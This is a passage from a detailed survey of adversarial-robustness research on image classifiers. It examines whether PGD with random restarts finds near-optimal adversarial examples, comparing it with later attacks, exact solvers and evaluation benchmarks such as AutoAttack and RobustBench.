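To make an attack independent of scale, Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference of logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum is over the wrong classes, z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change this difference of logits ratio.

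A loss that matches the classifier's decision more closely does not always make a stronger attack. On the CIFAR-10 contest network, APGD left accuracy at 46.03% with the DLR loss but 44.56% with cross-entropy. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that no single loss was reliable on every network. It proposes changing the loss partway through a run, and combining cross-entropy with DLR in this way lowered accuracy by a further 1.39 points on average.

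### One target class at a time

Gowal and colleagues found a simpler reason why runs on the margin loss miss adversarial examples. The loss compares the correct class only with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and that class may never overtake the correct one.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. In the right half of the allowed range, class 1 is the strongest rival, but it stays below the correct class even at the edge. In the left half, class 2 is the strongest rival and overtakes the correct class near the edge. A run that starts on the right moves to the right edge and fails. With two random restarts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. In a more extreme version, where class 2 is the strongest rival only near the left edge, the success rate falls to 25%.

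The MultiTargeted attack gives each run one wrong class t and maximizes z_t − z_y. With ten classes, it has nine such objectives. If the network is linear throughout the box, each difference z_t − z_y is linear too, so a long enough run reaches that difference's maximum from any start. The highest margin in the box is the largest of these nine maxima. Nine such runs, one per wrong class, will therefore find it, while random restarts on the margin loss may not.

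This can also make agreement between restarts misleading. Suppose the highest-scoring wrong class at almost every random start is one that no allowed perturbation can make the network predict. Almost every run then moves toward that class and ends at a similar loss. Few or no runs target the class that could fool the network, even though an objective aimed at that class would be easy to maximize.

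The results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD stopped improving as they added restarts, while MultiTargeted with one run per class did better than hundreds of PGD restarts. With equal compute on the contest network, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05% and tuned PGD lowered it to 44.51%. Gowal and colleagues also computed the logits' gradients at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. On the CIFAR-10 networks, these gradients lay mostly along a few directions, which suggests that the networks are close to linear inside the box.

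The MNIST network was much less linear, and the ranking reversed there, with tuned PGD lowering accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43%. Each objective has several local maxima on such an irregular surface, and MultiTargeted has fewer restarts for each objective because it divides its budget among nine. Gowal and colleagues therefore concluded that restarts mattered much more on this network than the choice of loss.

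### Starts that differ in pixels but not in logits

Tashiro and colleagues argue that starting points far apart in pixel space can still produce nearly the same logits, so the runs get stuck in similar local optima. Under this rival explanation, the final losses would agree because every run repeats much the same search, whether or not higher losses exist elsewhere.

A rough calculation for a linear score shows why this is plausible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If their weights all have the same magnitude, uniform noise typically changes the score only about 1% as much as the best perturbation does, because most of the random changes cancel out. Random starts spread across the allowed box in pixel space therefore give nearly the same output.

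Output-diversified initialization (ODI) spreads the starts over the outputs instead. For each restart, the attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class, then takes a few gradient steps (by default, two of size ε) that raise the weighted sum of the logits. PGD starts from the resulting image.

Tashiro and colleagues compared the two kinds of start on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The table gives average distances between pairs of runs on the same image, over 100 test images, and the average cosine similarity between their gradients. A similarity of 1 means two gradients point in the same direction.

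| Measure | Random pixel starts | ODI starts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance between starts | 1.419 | 2.178 |
| Logit distance between starts | 0.376 | 6.406 |
| Gradient similarity at starts | 0.900 | 0.672 |
| Pixel distance between end points | 1.152 | 1.302 |
| Logit distance between end points | 0.572 | 1.091 |
| Gradient similarity at end points | 0.939 | 0.881 |

ODI starts were 17 times as far apart in logits as random pixel starts. The random starts already had similar gradients, and the gradients were even more similar where the runs ended.

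These figures also differ from the nearly random distances and right angles that Mądry and colleagues reported. In Tashiro and colleagues' experiment, the runs ended closer together than they started. If every run had moved every colour value to an edge of its range, a distance of 1.152 would mean that two end points shared 89% of their values and that the angle between their perturbations was only 39°. The angle would be wider if some values stopped short of an edge, but these end points still look more like variations on one solution than unrelated maxima.

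For one CIFAR-10 image, Tashiro and colleagues also plotted the margins from 100 random restarts and 100 ODI restarts. The random starts all had margins near −1.0, and most of those runs failed because their margins were still below zero at the end. The ODI starts had widely varying margins and led to successful attacks. Most random restarts therefore stopped at a mediocre loss on a trained network, although a gradient attack could reach a higher one.

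Over the whole test set, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 contest network was 46.03% after 20 random restarts and 44.32% after 20 restarts with ODI. This difference overstates ODI's benefit, because both attacks used the margin loss, which is weak on this network. PGD with cross-entropy reached 45.21% with 10 restarts, so ODI's result was 0.89 points better than the stronger baseline. On the MNIST network, accuracy was 90.31% after 20 random restarts and 90.06% after 20 with ODI, a difference of 25 images. Similar starts therefore explain the agreement better on CIFAR-10, where the original clusters were also tighter.

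Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helps more on CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-10 networks are more nonlinear. Measurements by Gowal and colleagues suggest the opposite. Near-linearity is also enough to explain similar logits, since random changes cancel out in a linear score.

### An attack without gradients

*Square Attack* (2019) presents a random search that uses only the network's output scores. The search starts with vertical stripes of perturbation, then repeatedly picks a random square and changes all its pixels together, keeping a change only if it improves the attack. With 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, it lowered accuracy on the MNIST contest network to 88.25%, 0.04 points above the accuracy reached by the 1,800 long restarts of tuned PGD.

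Square Attack did well on MNIST even with a small budget. Croce and Hein report 88.56% accuracy after one run of 5,000 queries, while 50 PGD restarts reached 89.62% with 5,000 gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, however, one run left accuracy at 53.10%, far above where PGD leaves it. The thresholding in the MNIST network's first layer probably explains the difference, since Square Attack can move a pixel across a threshold in one jump.

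The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so Square Attack is not a counterexample. But it does weaken the claim by Mądry and colleagues that their guarantee would be stronger against attackers without gradients. The Boundary Attack had already weakened that claim in the ℓ2 ball, and Square Attack weakened it in the ℓ∞ ball, for which they had trained the network.

Square Attack was also efficient on networks where PGD needs many restarts. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, one run lowered accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 5.0% after 10,000 PGD restarts. In the ℓ2 ball, where the adversarially trained MNIST network masks its gradients, 100 restarts helped PGD lower accuracy from 69.2% to 36.0% at ε = 2.5, but one run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%.

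### The gap on other robust networks

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack. It consists of APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn, Square Attack, and FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

The table below compares PGD, at its best fixed step size, with APGD and the full ensemble. PGD and APGD each had five runs of 100 steps, and targeted APGD had nine. All the networks except the first are for CIFAR-10. TRADES is the variant of adversarial training discussed earlier, and the network with ImageNet pre-training comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last network comes from Unsupervised Adversarial Training, which uses additional data.

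| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST contest | 90.75% | 89.40% | 90.57% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10 contest | 44.83% | 44.56% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.24% | 55.08% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| ImageNet pre-training | 57.13% | 57.00% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
| Unsupervised Adversarial Training | 60.72% | 59.86% | 56.27% | 56.03% |

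PGD was within 0.8 points of AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 contest network, but the gap was 2.2 to 4.7 points on the other three CIFAR-10 networks. Taking better steps on the same loss closed little of this gap, while targeting one class at a time closed nearly all of it. PGD was therefore fairly good at raising cross-entropy on these networks, but that was not the best way to fool them.

For the network with ImageNet pre-training, AutoAttack also gives a figure of 54.92% on the whole test set. Mosbach measured 52.9% on 1,000 images, and the difference is small enough to come from the choice of images.

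Ordinary restarts revealed little of these gaps. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with one PGD run, 20 ordinary restarts and 20 ODI restarts. The ordinary restarts lowered accuracy by 0.40 to 3.20 percentage points, and ODI lowered it by a further 0.84 to 16.97. On every network, the further drop from ODI was at least twice the drop from ordinary restarts. With Unsupervised Adversarial Training, ordinary restarts lowered accuracy only from 62.63% to 61.93%, which looks like convergence, but ODI lowered it to 57.43%.

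The largest drop was on a network trained with feature scattering, another variant of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 56.49% after 20 ordinary restarts and 39.52% after 20 ODI restarts. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.64%.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks, not counting defences that involve randomness. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13. For the remaining network, the developers had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. A thorough attack from the PGD family can therefore match AutoAttack, although a routine one is often much weaker.

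### Do these attacks refute the conjecture?

Whether later attacks found "significantly better local maxima than PGD" depends on how "better" is measured and which version of PGD is the baseline.

The conjecture held up well for accuracy on the two contest networks. The best later attacks lowered accuracy by 0.21 points more than the strongest tuned PGD on MNIST and 0.52 points more on CIFAR-10. No one came close to breaking either network, despite years of open contests. A single PGD run in 2017 would have overestimated accuracy by 4.5 points on MNIST and about 3 on CIFAR-10, but many other defences of the period lost far more accuracy.

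The claim failed as a rule for judging single images. This is the reading closest to its evidence, since the restart experiment was about single images. Under this rule, if every restart fails on an image, other gradient attacks will fail too. But on the CIFAR-10 contest network, at least 52 images withstood 180 long restarts but not another gradient attack. On the network trained with Unsupervised Adversarial Training, at least 450 images withstood 20 ordinary restarts but not ODI.

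As worded, the conjecture is about the height of maxima, and the contests cannot settle it because they record only accuracy. Any misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so if PGD's best loss on an image is below that, a successful attack must have found a higher loss. On an image like the one in the CIFAR-10 panel, where 20 runs ended between 0.2 and 0.3, a successful attack would have to more than double the loss. But if PGD's best loss is between 0.69 and 2.30, another attack can succeed at a lower loss than PGD reached.

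The average losses Croce and Hein measured show that better steps do find higher cross-entropy. But the conjecture sets no threshold for "significantly better", so these results cannot refute it on this reading either.

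## What exact solvers found that PGD had missed

Every accuracy in the two contests comes from an attack, so even the lowest is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a small enough network, an exact solver can find the true value because, given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example in the box around each input or proves that there is none. If it finds one where PGD failed, all of PGD's restarts missed it, however closely their losses agreed.

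This is possible because a ReLU network is linear apart from its on/off switches. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and z stays between l (negative) and u (positive) for every image in the box. Add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and require h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a). These inequalities force h to equal 0 if a = 0 and z if a = 1, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. The rest of the network is linear, and so are the limits on the pixels and the condition that a given wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. The search is then a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but may overestimate what an attacker can achieve. If this version does not rule out an adversarial example, the solver sets one a to 0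 and then to 1, repeats the calculation for each case, and discards the cases that cannot contain one.

### How many vulnerable images PGD missed

Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a fast solver of this kind. Later versions of the paper, published in 2019 with Kai Xiao as a coauthor, compare the solver with PGD on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The solver found adversarial examples for every image where PGD found one, and for others where PGD failed.

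The table gives each network's error rate on the test images without an attack, under PGD, and under the worst perturbation in the box. The last two columns are calculated from these error rates. One is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, excluding images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The other is the share of images that the network still classified correctly under PGD that were in fact vulnerable.

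| Network | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed | Survivors that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-MLP_B | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% | 0.8% |
| LPd-CNN_A | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| LPd-CNN_A | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% | 1.3% |
| LPd-CNN_A | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% | 4.0% |
| LPd-CNN_A | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% | 16% |

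Adv-MLP_B has two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD. Of the images it classified correctly, 572 had an adversarial example in the box, and PGD failed to find one for 71 of them, or 12%. (An earlier version of the paper gives the exact error as 9.68%, which would make the share 11%.) LPd-CNN_A is a small convolutional architecture, trained separately for each ε to lower a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

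At ε = 0.1, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point on both networks. More than 99% of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example were robust, but mainly because few images were vulnerable. At ε = 0.4, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and about one in six of the images for which it found no adversarial example was vulnerable.

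How much this counts against restarts depends on how many PGD used. The paper gives PGD's step counts for training, but no steps or restarts for the attack in this comparison. Its appendix describes PGD's success rates as coming from a single random start, so the table probably also shows what one run missed. Restarts would have found some of these examples. On the MNIST contest network, 50 restarts achieved almost two thirds of the drop in accuracy between one run and the best attack submitted. If they found the same share of the missed examples on LPd-CNN_A at ε = 0.4, PGD would still miss about 15% of the vulnerable images.

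*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarial example that PGD missed despite random restarts. They ran PGD on an image of an eight against a small convolutional network, with ε = 0.1, 200 steps and 10 random restarts. The network still classified the worst perturbation PGD found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classified as a two.

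PGD can miss an adversarial example without missing a higher loss, because a successful attack can have a lower cross-entropy than a failed one. The miss rates may therefore be partly due to the choice of loss function.

They also don't refute the first-order conjecture, because the solver uses the network's weights and not just its gradients. Another gradient attack might have found the same examples, as the attacks that target one class at a time did on CIFAR-10. But the comparison with cryptography fits these networks badly, because it depends on adversarial examples being hard to find. On LPd-CNN_A at ε = 0.4, the solver averaged five seconds per image, so an attacker with the weights could easily have found the 976 examples that PGD missed.

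### Misses close to the limit

In their appendix, Tjeng and Tedrake examined which adversarial examples PGD misses on four LPd-CNN_A networks, each trained for a different ε. For each vulnerable image, the solver found the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. They sorted the images by this size into bins 0.01 wide and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each bin.

PGD was very successful when the smallest adversarial perturbation was well below ε in size, but its success rate fell sharply as that size approached ε. The paper explains that a run succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example. If a small perturbation can fool the network, adversarial examples tend to fill more of the box, and their basins are likely to be larger too.

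This tendency has exceptions. On a linear model, PGD finds adversarial examples even if they fill only a tiny region around the best corner, because a long enough run always ends there.

The heights of the local maxima probably matter too. If a change of 0.1 per pixel can fool the network and the limit is 0.4, even a mediocre local maximum may be high enough, so PGD's success on such images is weak evidence of near-optimality. If the smallest successful change is 0.39, only the best perturbations in the box succeed. Images this close to the limit are a stricter test, but PGD may fail on them with a loss only slightly too low.

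Among images whose smallest adversarial perturbation was the same size, well below either network's ε, PGD succeeded less often on the network trained for the larger ε, so closeness to the limit was not the only factor in its failures.

The bins cannot show how much restarts would help. Suppose PGD succeeds on half the images in a bin. If each run has a 50% chance of succeeding on each image, ten runs would break 99.9% of them. If PGD always succeeds on half the images and never on the rest, ten runs would break no more images than one. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledge that they would have needed several starts per image to estimate PGD's success rate on each one.

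### How close gradient attacks came to the smallest perturbation

The best evidence from exact solvers in favour of gradient attacks comes from *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017). It measured how much larger an attack's perturbation was than the smallest one that works, rather than fixing ε.

The attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which uses gradient descent to minimize the perturbation's size plus a penalty that disappears once the network outputs a chosen wrong class. Carlini and colleagues then used Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, to check whether an adversarial example existed within a given distance. They repeatedly narrowed the range of possible distances until they had located the smallest distance at which one existed to within 0.001.

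They did this for ten MNIST images and all nine wrong classes, which makes 90 tests per network. The network had three hidden layers of only 24 units each, and they trained one version normally and another adversarially. These are the averages in ℓ∞ norm for the tests that Reluplex finished:

| Training | Tests finished | Perturbation found by the attack | Smallest perturbation | Average improvement |
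|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 12% |
| Adversarial | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 12% |

The improvement on the adversarially trained network was only 6% in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks produce near-optimal adversarial examples, and that this supports the claim that first-order attacks are "universal". The averages may overstate or understate the attack's performance, because Reluplex timed out on more than half of the tests on the standard network.

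The results are also evidence that adversarial training does more than hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks. If it only hid them, the attack's perturbations would be further from the smallest possible size on the adversarially trained network than on the standard one. On the 35 tests that Reluplex finished for both networks, it improved on the attack's perturbations by 12.3% with standard training and 11.2% with adversarial training. The smallest perturbation grew from 0.039 to 0.165 on average with adversarial training, which made the network much more robust to any attack, although it shrank in 7 of the 35 tests.

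#### A small gap in distance can cause many misses

An attack can come within 12% of the smallest perturbation and still miss 11% of vulnerable images. If it always needs a perturbation 12% larger than the smallest one, then at ε = 0.1 it fails on every image whose smallest adversarial perturbation is between 0.089 and 0.1. If the smallest perturbations for the vulnerable images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, that is 11% of those images, about the share that PGD missed at this ε in the solver comparison. The match is partly luck, because the attacks and networks were different, but the calculation shows that the two papers' results are compatible, even though they seem to conflict on how well gradient attacks work.

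The 12% is also an average of very uneven results. In many tests, the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's. For an image of a nine on the adversarially trained network, the solver improved on the attack by 21% to 47%, depending on the target class. When the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for others too, so trying every class would not reliably have fixed this.

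#### Random starts did not help

Carlini and colleagues found that gradient descent had often moved away from the best adversarial example at first and ended at a worse local optimum. When they started with a small step from the original image towards the best example, gradient descent converged to that example. But taking random steps first "does not help significantly".

The basin of the best example extended almost to the original image, yet random starts seldom led there, which matters more for the original restart experiment than the 12% does. This suggests that the basin was narrow in most directions, and that an attacker who didn't already know the answer would have had little chance of choosing the right direction. More random restarts might have kept reaching the same inferior result. Carlini and colleagues give no figures for this test, so it isn't clear how many random starts would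 have been enough.

### Which networks a solver can settle

Exact solvers are slow because, in the worst case, they must try every combination of switches. Reluplex took a median of two to three days per test. On a network of the same size, Tjeng and Tedrake cut this by a factor of 10 to 100, although their slowest test still took more than eight hours. Most of that time went into proving that no smaller adversarial example existed. In each of the ten slowest tests, the solver took no more than five minutes to find an adversarial example within 10% of the smallest possible size.

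Solving time depends less on the total number of ReLUs than on how many can be either on or off within the box. If a ReLU is on for every allowed image, or off for every one, the solver needs no variable a for it. With ε = 0.1, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs in LPd-CNN_A could be either on or off. Adv-CNN_A, which has the same architecture but was trained on adversarial examples from PGD, had an average of 546. Its average solving time was 136 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for LPd-CNN_A.

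The solver stopped after 20 minutes per image, which left many images on Adv-CNN_A unresolved, so the network's exact error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%. The PGD error was 4.10%, including the 0.96% of images misclassified without an attack. Excluding those images, PGD may have missed 3% to 50% of the vulnerable ones. The solver averaged only 15 seconds per image on a certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, because fewer than 2% of the ReLUs were undecided.

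Large networks that solvers can handle thus tend to be ones that training made easy to verify. PGD may behave differently on the networks from the restart experiment. Adv-MLP_B, the adversarially trained network with an exact answer for every image, has 400 ReLUs. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has about 25,000 in its first layer alone (32 filters at each of 784 pixels), and its ε is three times as large, so we can't assume the 12% miss rate applies to it.

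### Images that survived hundreds of restarts

For some images, attacks find no adversarial example and solvers cannot prove that none exists. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack for these cases. It searches over the on/off states of the ReLUs instead of moving through the space of images.

Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the network is linear, and the best perturbation with those states is easy to find. Branch and bound, described above for mixed-integer programs, avoids trying every combination of states by discarding groups that cannot contain an adversarial example. Unlike PGD, it does not have to follow a path of rising loss, so it can reach a region of high loss even when the loss would have to fall along the way.

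In conference slides on BaB-Attack, Zhang defines the hard cases as those that no verifier could prove robust and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps could break. Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack found adversarial examples where existing input-space attacks had failed. It was also faster and more successful than a general-purpose solver, which, according to the slides, cannot use GPUs or build on the results of attacks that need less computation.

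These cases are closer to the original experiment than those in the table of miss rates, because PGD had hundreds of restarts and half a million steps per image. AutoAttack's other gradient attacks had failed too, so the misses were not due only to PGD's step size or loss. However, Zhang and colleagues chose cases on which strong attacks had failed, so their results show that such misses exist, but not how common they are.

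#### Adversarial examples planted in training

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers by training networks to contain adversarial examples that attacks do not find. When a verifier certifies an image as robust and no attack succeeds, there is usually no way to know whether the certification is correct. If the image has a planted adversarial example, it is already known not to be robust, so the certification must be wrong.

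The benchmark keeps a planted example only if AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both find no adversarial example in the box. PGD alone computes five million gradients, yet 22 of the 26 networks still had at least seven hidden examples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included such networks among its tests. Each of these tests has an adversarial example, so a verifier that reports a proof of robustness on one probably has a bug.

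The hidden examples tend to lie very close to the decision boundary, which is why attacks miss them, according to *SoundnessBench*. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested that one could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have many images whose smallest adversarial perturbation is only just within ε. The planted examples prove that an image can be vulnerable even when a thousand restarts fail. Because the training was designed to create them, they don't show how often ordinary adversarial training produces such examples.

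#### Measuring the shortfall in height

Most of these comparisons record only whether an attack succeeded. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a new verifier, also compares the values that attacks reach with the true optimum. Verifiers typically search for the smallest lead that the correct class can have over a wrong one. The lead under any allowed perturbation is an upper bound on that minimum, and the optimality gap is the difference between them. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 cases, with perturbation limits of 0.01 and 0.03, PGD's gap was often above 0.2, while the gap for the verifier's own search stayed below 0.005.

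Whether PGD is near-optimal depends on gaps like this one, but PGD ran for only 0.002 seconds on average in this comparison, which leaves little time for long runs or many restarts. The paper also treats PGD as giving no bound when it fails to fool the network, although a failed perturbation gives a valid bound too. The reported gaps therefore come only from attacks that had already succeeded, where a larger margin would not have changed the measured accuracy. The comparison omits the gap between PGD's best failed perturbation and the true optimum, which is the gap that matters for images on which PGD fails.

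## How the universality claim was narrowed, and how restarts are used now

Little more than a year after Mądry and colleagues proposed the first-order conjecture, other researchers were citing it as established. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) wrote in the abstract of *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* that recent work "has shown" PGD to be a universal first-order adversary. Later guidelines on testing defences included PGD as one of several attacks. Researchers still commonly use restarts, but now for two purposes that need very different evidence.

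### A conjecture cited as a fact

The wording of the claim varies even within Zheng and colleagues' paper. In the introduction, they write that Mądry and colleagues "suggest" that PGD is universal and that later work strengthens "the hypothesis". A few pages later, they call universality a "fact" and take it to imply that a network robust to PGD should be robust to every first-order attack.

The later work, by Carlini and colleagues, compares a gradient attack with an exact solver. Zheng and colleagues cite its finding that adversarial training increased the distortion needed to fool a network by a factor of 4.2. That number measures how well the training worked, not how PGD compares with other attacks. A more relevant finding from the same work would have been that the gradient attack's perturbations were, on average, within about 12% of the smallest possible size.

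Zheng and colleagues' own results are evidence against universality. PGD attacks each image separately, whereas their attack links the images in a batch. It adds a term to each image's own gradient, and this term depends on the loss gradients at the other images and on how similar the images are. The attack is first-order because it uses no information about the network beyond loss gradients. A single run lowered accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to about 90.5%, compared with 92.5% for a single run of PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the corresponding figures were 67.6% and 71.5%.

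Restarts narrowed the gap but did not close it. With 50 runs on the MNIST contest network, the new attack lowered accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.62% for PGD. With 10 runs on the CIFAR-10 contest network, it still beat PGD by half a point. Both attacks had the same number of runs in each comparison, but not necessarily the same computation per run.

Zheng and colleagues argue that PGD's examples are not globally optimal because PGD generates them independently. But each image has its own loss and its own allowed box, so maximizing each image's loss separately also maximizes the average. Linking the images can lower accuracy further only by leading the search to adversarial examples that PGD misses. The paper therefore repeats the conjecture while providing evidence against its stronger readings.

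A later paper also made the claim stronger. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) summarizes the restart experiment as evidence that PGD "reliably approximates the worst-case adversarial perturbation within the first-order threat model". This merges the conjecture about first-order attacks with the stronger claim that PGD finds near-optimal adversarial examples.

### What later guidelines kept and dropped

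Mądry helped write two of the papers that narrowed the claim. One was *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in 2019. Dimitris Tsipras, who also co-wrote the original PGD paper, was another coauthor.

The guidelines kept PGD as a standard attack and random restarts as one way to strengthen it, but dropped the idea that resisting PGD is enough to show robustness. They recommend using different kinds of attacks, including some that use no gradients, and judging each image by the most effective attack on it. If PGD were universal in the strong sense, a second gradient attack would add almost nothing to such a test. The guidelines also include checks, such as whether more iterations still lower accuracy, that can expose a weak attack but can't prove that an attack is strong.

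In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and his colleagues still relied largely on gradient descent, often with a new objective, but concluded that no single strategy would have been enough for all 13.

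That conclusion rules out a universal attack, in the sense of one that works against every defence. It is weaker evidence against the original conjecture, which takes the loss as given and concerns how high a gradient method can push it. Some of the 13 defences detected adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly, so the attacker first had to work out which loss to maximize.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, made the change routine. It ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack instead of PGD, although AutoAttack still relies mainly on gradient search. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks that lower a defence's accuracy further, so its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. It excludes some classifiers, including those with random outputs, because a fixed set of attacks may be unreliable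 on them.

None of these works shows that a first-order attack can find much higher losses than a well-tuned PGD on the original ℓ∞ networks. But because of them, developers can no longer infer robustness to other gradient attacks from robustness to PGD, and have to test against those attacks too. Mądry and colleagues also conceded in 2019 that PGD overestimated their MNIST network's ℓ2 robustness.

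### Restarts that find more adversarial examples

Using restarts to strengthen an attack requires no assumption about the loss surface, because each adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable, however many runs it took to find.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured the benefit of restarts on ImageNet photographs. They limited the perturbation's ℓ1 norm to 20, with colour values from 0 to 1. They ran an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD five times on 700 images that a network with standard training had classified correctly. After each run, they kept the result with the highest cross-entropy so far for each image.

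| Runs | Attack success | Net gain in images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | |
| 2 | 91.14% | 17 |
| 3 | 91.71% | 4 |
| 4 | 91.86% | 1 |
| 5 | 92.43% | 4 |

The fourth run succeeded on only one new image, which an evaluator might have taken for a plateau, but the fifth succeeded on four more. The benefit was similar on CIFAR-10, where using five runs instead of one raised the success rate from 95.58% to 98.08% on 4,750 images.

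#### A smaller allowed set as a check

Shirian and colleagues also ran the attack with a cap that prevented any single colour value from changing by more than 64/255 (about 0.25). Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could never do better with the cap. But one capped run succeeded on 92.71% of the images, slightly more than five uncapped runs, and five capped runs succeeded on 94.43%.

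After five runs of each attack, the capped attack had broken 18 of the 53 images that survived the uncapped one, so about a third of these apparent survivors were vulnerable within the original limit.

Restarts may not fully explain those 18 misses. Choosing runs by cross-entropy can discard a successful one, and the risk is greater with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where only a loss above ln 1,000, about 6.91, guarantees misclassification. For some of the 18 images, this rule may have discarded an uncapped run that succeeded. Counting an attack as successful if any run succeeded would have avoided this.

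The discrepancy was largest for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. A single uncapped run succeeded on 63.50% of 800 ImageNet images, while a single run capped at 32/255 succeeded on 78.75%. The uncapped run therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 122 images.

These results concern ℓ1 perturbations and networks without adversarial training, so they do not measure what PGD misses on the networks in the original experiment. But they show that an evaluator who searches a smaller set can sometimes find adversarial examples that PGD missed, without needing an exact solver or a new attack.

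### Restarts as proof that an evaluation is sound

Researchers also use restarts to argue that few adversarial examples remain to be found. They draw this conclusion when accuracy stops falling as they add runs. The inference has the same weakness as the original one, because a plateau shows only that more runs of the same attack would probably find little.

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) took stable accuracy across PGD restarts as a sign that their classifier, FLSS, did not mask its gradients. FLSS adds random noise to its internal features 100 times, takes a majority vote, and can reject an image if the vote is too divided. On CIFAR-10, without rejection, its accuracy was 54.61% after one 100-step PGD run and 54.57% after ten.

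For their main results, Addepalli and colleagues combined six gradient attacks, including PGD, Auto-PGD with two losses, and attacks that maximize the margin. The table compares both tests for FLSS and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. These figures were computed without rejecting any images.

| Dataset and network | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | Six attacks |
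|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FLSS | 54.61% | 54.57% | 51.00% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 53.92% | 53.92% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-100, FLSS | 29.16% | 29.01% | 25.57% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 31.28% | 31.11% | 25.16% |

On the AWP network for CIFAR-10, nine extra PGD runs did not change accuracy, but the six attacks lowered it by 4.12 points, or 412 test images. The attacks that found these adversarial examples were also first-order. The gap was larger for FLSS with rejection on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on accepted images was 67.72% after ten PGD runs and 56.16% under the six attacks.

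Addepalli and colleagues may well be right that FLSS does not mask its gradients. Accuracy under PGD fell to zero as they enlarged the allowed perturbation, and the gradient-free Square Attack was much weaker than PGD. Averaging gradients over many noise samples did not strengthen PGD. But the plateau adds little to this evidence, because a network that masks its gradients can also produce a plateau.

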